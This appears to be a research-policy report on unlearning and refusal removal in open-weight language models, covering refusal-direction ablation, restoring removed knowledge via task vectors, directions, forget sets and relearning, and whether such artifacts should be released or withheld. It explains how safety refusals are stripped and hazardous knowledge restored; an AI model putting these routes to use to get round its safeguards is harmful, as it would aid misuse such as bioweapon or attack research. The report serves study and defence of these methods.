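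The difference is too large for grading to explain, but it doesn't measure exactly what the modifications did. The five unmodified models almost certainly don't include the original of every modified one, and the 20 were not a random sample. Some of their makers had probably removed refusal by fine-tuning rather than ablation. The study also counted gibberish and technical errors as non-compliance, so the modified models refused less than 20% of the requests. In a 2026 pilot test, two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests.

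Ablation seems to reduce these models' general ability only slightly. One popular ablated version of Qwen3.5 27B, with about 216,000 downloads, scored 83.8% on MMLU in a 2026 test, compared with 84.4% for the original. Its two multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, fell more, by 5.8 and 6.9 points. Arditi and colleagues had seen smaller drops. The publisher describes this version as a crude proof of concept, so some of the extra loss may come from careless editing. The 2026 test didn't include a more careful ablation of the same model, which would have shown whether it did.

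It is hard to find out what people do with models that run on their own computers, because the developers can't see the requests. WYSU reports that several people said they had used ablated models to generate pornography, and that someone in an extremist chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. The models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and helping police simulate possible attacks. These anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how much harm the models have caused.

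### Why these counts say little about unlearning

A model that stops refusing still has only the knowledge it had before, so counting such models doesn't show how often people restore knowledge that a developer has removed. The searches were for labels that indicate missing safeguards, which a model with restored biology knowledge might not have.

There may also be few popular models with unlearned knowledge to restore. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. None of it mentioned training to resist tampering, a category in which the paper also discusses unlearning. Developers may have done such training without reporting it. But if unlearned models are rare among those people use, hardly anyone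 outside research has had a reason to reverse the unlearning, and the controlled experiments are a much better guide to how difficult reversal would be.

### What each artifact adds

The risk from a removal tool depends on what its holder could do without it. If the original model is public, a tool that only restores it is almost useless to an attacker, who can download the original. If the developer has published only the edited model, the same tool may be as useful to an attacker as the original model. If the developer has published neither, customers can't apply a vector or a module, but someone who stole the edited weights could.

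| Artifact | Gain if the original is public | Gain if only the edited model is public | Who could rebuild it cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | A ready-made expert, but no help in restoring the original | The original and the expert | Anyone with the original and suitable data |
| Expert checkpoint | More of the capability than the original has | The same | Anyone with a similar model and suitable data |
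| Direction that undoes unlearning | Little | Partial recovery of suppressed knowledge | Anyone with both models; others can approximate it |
| Forget set | Training data for any model | The same | Depends on how much of the subject the holder needs |
| Checkpoints from before and after | Clues to what the developer deleted | The original, and the same clues | Nobody, but earlier downloaders may have both |
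| Removable module | Nothing, if the public original includes it | The capability, at once | Nobody outside, though they could teach the model the subject |

### Task vectors and expert checkpoints

Suppose a developer subtracts a vector for hazardous biology from a private model and publishes the result. Someone who obtains the vector can add it back. The vector is therefore as sensitive as the original weights, and the developer should protect it equally well. If the original model is already public, the subtraction protects only people who choose to use the edited version, and a leak of the vector makes little difference to whether others can get the capability.

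The vector isn't quite harmless even then, because adding it to the public original produces the expert. An outsider with suitable data could train a similar expert, so the leak mainly saves them the work of collecting that data, which could be substantial for a subject with little good public text.

An expert checkpoint is riskier to keep because anyone who steals it can use it immediately, without a second model. The developer has little use for it after computing the vector and could delete it, as Kim and colleagues' method allows. Deletion is less attractive to a developer who expects to repeat the removal or wants to let an auditor inspect it. That developer could keep the data and settings and retrain the expert when needed, but would then have to protect the data instead.

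A developer that deletes everything also can't use methods such as CATA, which need all earlier forget vectors for each new request. Anyone who stole the whole archive could restore everything the developer had removed, so if the original model is private, the archive should have the same protection as the model.

### Directions

Keeping a refusal direction secret offers almost no protection. Using one requires access to the model's activations, and someone with that access can compute the direction from a few hundred prompts. Publishing a chat model therefore also makes its refusal direction available.

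The case is less clear for directions that undo unlearning. Xiang and colleagues and Arditi and Chughtai computed theirs using the original model, which an outsider may not have. But Sharma and Trivedi partially recovered the removed capability using only the unlearned model and some biology questions, so withholding such a direction gives limited protection.

### Forget sets

Unlike the other artifacts, a forget set is readable by people and isn't tied to one model. Someone could use it to train another company's model, or one that had never learned the subject.

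Withholding the texts used for removal does little to protect the suppressed knowledge, because training the model on a few other texts from the same field can restore much of it, as Łucki and colleagues found with the unlearning method RMU.

A filtered model is different because the training text has to supply the missing facts, and obtaining that text may be the main obstacle. The WMDP biology set consists of scientific papers, so it presumably adds only the selection of those papers. A specialist might be able to make a similar selection for much less money.

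### Checkpoints from before and after

People who downloaded an earlier public version of a model can keep it after the developer replaces it. Comparing the two versions can expose deleted text better than using the old version alone. This hardly matters for hazardous knowledge, since the old version already has it. It matters more for private information, because a person's deletion request could lead others to the text that person wanted removed.

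The developer can't prevent this by keeping both models secret, because it has already published the older one. Handling many deletion requests in one update might help, as it did in Hu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, but that result may not hold for text.

### Removable modules

Developers can delete most artifacts once a removal is complete, but they may want to keep a removable module so that approved users can have the capability. The module then has to stay on a server for as long as they offer that access. A thief has to steal both the core and the module of a GRAM model if the core is private, but only the module if the developer has published the core without its hazardous modules, as Roland and colleagues suggest.

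### What research groups release and withhold

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues proposed using unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge while still giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the unrestricted model through the developer's servers. The developer has to keep the original weights to provide this access, so it can reverse the unlearning exactly.

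The group initially handled the biology forget set more cautiously than its other data. An older copy of the project's documentation, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, has download links for the other datasets and instructions for requesting the biology set separately. On the request form, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, applicants list their institutional affiliations and the names and affiliations of all collaborators who might see the data. Academics must also name their principal investigator. Applicants agree not to share the data without permission.

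These terms create a record of who has the data and discourage casual copying, but they depend on applicants telling the truth. According to the form, applicants should write in if they have received nothing within 24 hours, which leaves little time for checks.

A later copy of the documentation replaces the request form with a link to Hugging Face, where the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists the forget sets for biology and cybersecurity. The listing is public, but downloading the data may still require approval, since Hugging Face lets owners restrict access.

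The same page lists versions of Zephyr-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B to which the group had applied RMU. The originals of all three were already public, so these releases gave nobody a new hazardous capability. They made it easier for other researchers to test RMU, and much of the evidence about its weaknesses comes from Zephyr-7B. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, published their filtered models but withheld the rejected documents.

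Some papers on removal methods discuss misuse in their impact statements. *Beyond Forgetting* warns that its methods could suppress safety behaviour, which happened in one of its experiments. Unlearning that ablated the refusal direction lowered Llama 3 8B's average WMDP score from 58.7 to 38.4, but also cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone who checked only the WMDP score would think the model had become safer.

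The paper recommends documenting the forget set, the retain set and the target concept, and reviewing them before deployment. That makes sense as long as the forget set itself isn't published. Roland and colleagues' impact statement calls for research on adversarial users and on combining their method with organisational safeguards, but doesn't discuss leaked modules.

### Recommendations and rules

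Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern testing. They argue that developers should test what a model can do after people have tampered with it by fine-tuning, steering, pruning or editing its weights. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but in other researchers' tests the best defences have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. A defence can also survive one kind of tampering and fail against another, as ILU did.

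Few developers report adversarial fine-tuning tests. Documentation for six of the ten language model families mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published results from such tests.

Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing models in stages. A developer could offer fine-tuning as a service before publishing the weights, and watch how people use the service while it can still withdraw the model. For an unlearned model, this stage would also let the developer check whether customers' ordinary fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge.

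Another of their proposals is to develop better methods for working out which model another one descends from. These could help investigators identify a model whose capability someone had restored. But existing methods mostly assume that a model has a single parent, and they don't yet handle models made by combining the weights of several, such as a published model with a leaked task vector added to it.

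The paper sorts its proposals into five areas: training data, tamper-resistant training, testing, staged release and tracing. None deals with how a developer should store or destroy the artifacts of a removal. A laboratory's security rules for model weights should cover experts and old checkpoints, which are complete models. The rules may or may not also cover a vector, a module or a list of rejected documents, depending on their wording, and a 100-megabyte file would be easy to overlook.

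Li and colleagues took legal advice when they built WMDP and followed US export controls, including the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict the transfer of some technical information with military uses. Such rules could plausibly apply to a forget set. It is less clear how they would apply to a vector, which is meaningless without a particular model but can restore hazardous knowledge when combined with that model.

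A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and classified tests of their cyber abilities. Those tests would presumably detect the effect of a vector or module only after someone had added it to a model. US lawmakers have taken an interest in models that do not refuse requests, and some attended a demonstration in April 2026, but their interest concerns finished models rather than the artifacts of unlearning.

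Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the hosting site Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other models without safeguards remained, and questioned how the site was applying its content policy.

### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting artifacts is that they make reversal easy. Relearning takes data, computing power and some skill, and the result is uncertain. Adding back the exact vector requires only access to the weights, and it restores everything that was removed. Restriction also leaves the developer free to publish the vector later, whereas a published vector can't be taken back.

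These arguments are strongest for a module that fits a published core, a vector subtracted from a private model, and documents that a developer filtered out of training, because an outsider would have to do substantial work to replace any of them. They are weak when the original is public or when anyone with the edited model can compute a good substitute.

Restricting models that have already had refusal removed is harder. Because 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, a hosting site could quickly reduce downloads by acting against a few publishers. But others could upload the same files again or make new versions in minutes. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that they plan to keep the tool available if hosting sites take down ablated models.

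### The case for openness

Outsiders have repeatedly found that removal methods such as RMU and TAR work less well than their inventors first thought. If developers kept every unlearned model private, users would have to trust the developers' claims.

Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that leading companies could filter their training data in the same way, but that outsiders don't know whether they do. She called the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about methods and test results as well as weights. They also point out that some developers' legal terms discourage good-faith testing of safeguards by outsiders.

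The developer of the removal tool also objects on political grounds to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and fears that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Casper and colleagues take the concern about concentrated power seriously, but think some models could enable serious misuse if developers published their weights. The political argument is more persuasive when applied to refusal, which can block legitimate requests, than to a module whose main use is in a specialised and dangerous field. Giving access only to approved users could serve most people with a good reason to use such a module, although someone would still have to decide whom to approve.

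Testing a removal rarely requires publishing the artifact that would reverse it. Anyone can try relearning, pruning or adversarial prompts with only the edited model. A tester would learn almost nothing from adding back the subtracted vector, because the algebra guarantees that it works. Some useful tests do need the original model, such as comparing its activations with the edited model's. When the original is private, the developer could give a few outside testers access on terms like SecureBio's and let them publish their results, including the failures.

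Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove that it left certain data out of training without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that generating these proofs for large models currently takes far too much computing power. A valid proof would show only what the developer had excluded, so testers would still have to find out how quickly the model could learn it.
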